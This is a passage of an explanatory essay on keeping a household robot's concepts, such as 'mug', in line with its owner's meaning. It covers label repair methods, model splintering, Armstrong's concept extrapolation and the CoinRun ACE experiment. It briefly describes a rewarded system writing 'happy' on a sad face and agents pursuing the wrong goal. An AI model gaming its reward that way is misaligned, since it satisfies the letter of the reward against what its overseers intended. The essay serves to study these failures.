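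A third approach helps the owner find out why a robot failed. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that has trained on ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when its new owner asks for a glass one. The owner can't tell whether the glass, the table or the mug's position caused the crash, so they demonstrate the task once. The system then looks for the smallest change to the image of the scene that makes the robot's planned actions match the demonstration. If changing the glass to ceramic is enough, the system shows the owner that version and asks whether the material should matter.

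If the owner says no, the system copies the demonstration into scenes with mugs of other materials and trains the robot on them. This widens the range of objects the robot treats as mugs without more demonstrations. But the owner might consider the glass object a cup, in which case the robot shouldn't treat it as a mug.

Twenty people gave 240 answers about failures in three simulated settings. They identified the cause significantly more accurately when they saw the altered scenes than when they saw only the failure. In a small pilot without altered scenes, none of five people did better than chance. When the difference mattered to the requested task, people recognised this 79% of the time, but their answers in the other 21% could have taught the robot to ignore something important. The method requires software that can edit the scene and a list of possible causes, which is hard to provide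 for a cluttered kitchen.

| Repair | What it asks of the person | Mismatch it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| FLEX | A sentence for each correction, plus demonstrations | A feature that is missing, too narrow or irrelevant |
| Feature traces | About ten guided movements for each feature | A missing feature that the person can show physically |
| Similarity judgements | Hundreds of choices, which several people can share | Missing features that the person can't name |
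| Altered scenes | One demonstration and a judgement about the cause | A label that is too narrow because of an irrelevant detail |

### What breaks an agreed map

A repaired label can stop matching later even if the repair was sound, most obviously when a new object appears. Bobu and Peng give the example of an octopus-shaped mug that a robot has never seen. The owner's enamel camping cup could cause the same problem, since it isn't one of the 20 objects on which the owner and the robot have compared labels.

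Retraining the robot to recognize glasses better may also change which objects it calls mugs, because both labels depend on the same network. An engineer's probe for "mug" may stop working too, because it was trained on the network's old activations.

The way people in the house use a label can change too. After buying a travel cup, the owner may start calling it "my mug", so the same request now refers to a different object. A new housemate may use "mug" only for things with handles. The robot would then have to keep track of who is speaking, because no single set of objects would match everyone's use of the word.

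Sometimes the world changes so much that an old definition no longer works. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) call this model splintering in *Concept Extrapolation*, and use death as an example. Doctors could once define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always followed. Heart surgery separated these events, so a police robot with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons.

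The enamel cup could split the label "mug" in the same way. Everything the owner previously called a mug was both used for drinking coffee and safe to microwave. The cup is metal, so it belongs with the mugs on the shelf, but the agent should not choose it when told to "warm the milk in a mug".

A change in the agent's own model can also split a concept. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes an AI system rewarded for pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them. While the smile and the word always appear together, the system doesn't have to distinguish them. Once it can change the writing, it can put "happy" on a picture of a sad face, and its old reward doesn't specify whether the face or the word counts.

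### Armstrong's concept extrapolation

Armstrong proposes that an AI system should extend its concepts whenever its model of the world changes, keeping as much of their original meaning as possible. He calls this concept extrapolation. Some cases are easy, such as recognizing that a repainted car is still a car. Others have more than one reasonable answer. For example, the everyday idea of temperature has led both to a precise quantity in physics and to the study of how hot things feel.

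The system first looks for features that used to occur together but no longer always do. It then forms a candidate meaning for each and either asks a person to choose or acts cautiously on all of them. New examples can help even without labels. Suppose a system has seen only pictures of a 0 above another 0 and a 1 above another 1. Its label could depend on the top digit, the bottom digit or any curve in either. Once it sees pictures of a 0 above a 1, the important question is whether the label depends on the top or the bottom digit.

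*CoinRun* reports a test of this idea in the game where agents had learned to run right instead of getting the coin. The ACE algorithm recorded the start of 50 levels where the coin was in a new place, and received no rewards there. It compared these recordings with its training data and produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. A person could then choose the goal by picking one of two pictures.

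| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Lead over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that simply moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The agent also turned back for a coin it had passed, which the standard agent didn't do. This is good evidence that the person's choice changed the agent's goal. Some of the higher score could have come from practice, because the ACE agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* found that varying the coin's position in the original training also works, but designers then have to anticipate the change. ACE didn't require that, although it did need levels where the coin and the wall were apart. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't examine how it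 narrowed the possibilities to two.

A kitchen may offer many more candidate definitions. Suppose the owner's old mugs all share ten properties, and "mug" could require any combination of one or more of them. That allows 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 definitions. Ten questions, each about an object that lacks just one of the properties, would settle which definition the owner uses. But a robot that gave every definition equal weight would give the owner's less than 0.1%. Asking therefore works much better than averaging when there are many candidates, provided that the robot considers the right properties.

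Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, points out another weakness of acting cautiously on all the candidates. One candidate might be that he always wants a high bank balance, and another that he wants a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Beyond that length, no compromise can satisfy both. Armstrong replies that a system should ignore a sudden reversal unless something in the person's behaviour suggests it. That seems right for the bank balance, but a system can apply the rule only if it can judge which changes are relevant. Armstrong also describes cautious combination as a placeholder, not a complete method.

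Critics in AI alignment doubt that the approach addresses the hardest part of the problem. Asking people about ambiguous cases can identify the concept they mean, but a much more capable system might still not pursue it. Armstrong accepts that no theory guarantees success and regards the question as largely experimental. The proposal is useful on a smaller scale for a household robot, because it gives the robot a reason to ask about the enamel cup before microwaving it.

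### A routine for rechecking

Franklin and colleagues recommend testing AI systems regularly and on varied data. Most changes put only some labels at risk, so retesting every label each week would waste the owner's time.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| A new object arrives | Labels that might cover it, and the rules that use them |
| Objects or furniture move | Spatial labels, and names that depend on a location |
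| The robot gets an update or further training | All important labels, and any probes |
| The owner's usage changes or someone moves in | The labels that person uses, against that person's answers |
| The robot takes on a new task | Labels in the task whose meaning may have split |
| Someone repairs a label | That label, similar ones and any that depend on it |

The owner should keep a fixed set of contrast scenes for these tests, such as a handleless mug beside the jug and the phone without the laptop. The robot must not train on them, or it could learn the right answers only for those scenes. Each test also needs a few new scenes, because the fixed set can't include objects acquired after it was put together.

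The owner and the robot should both answer again. The owner should keep the earlier answers, which are needed to tell whose answer has changed. If only the robot's has changed, its last update or repair is the likely cause, and undoing it may be the best remedy. If only the owner's has changed, the robot needs to learn the new usage.

Repairs need this check as much as other changes do. Suppose the owner shows the robot the two handleless mugs, and it drops handles from its definition. It now accepts all six mugs, but also the jug and three drinking glasses. Intersection over union rises slightly, from 4/7 (0.57) to 6/10 (0.60), while raw agreement falls from 85% to 80%. The rule against putting mugs in the dishwasher now protects all six, but three glasses also have to be washed by hand. If the robot allows only one name for each object, it has also stopped calling those three "glasses",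 and the owner won't discover that by testing "mug" alone.
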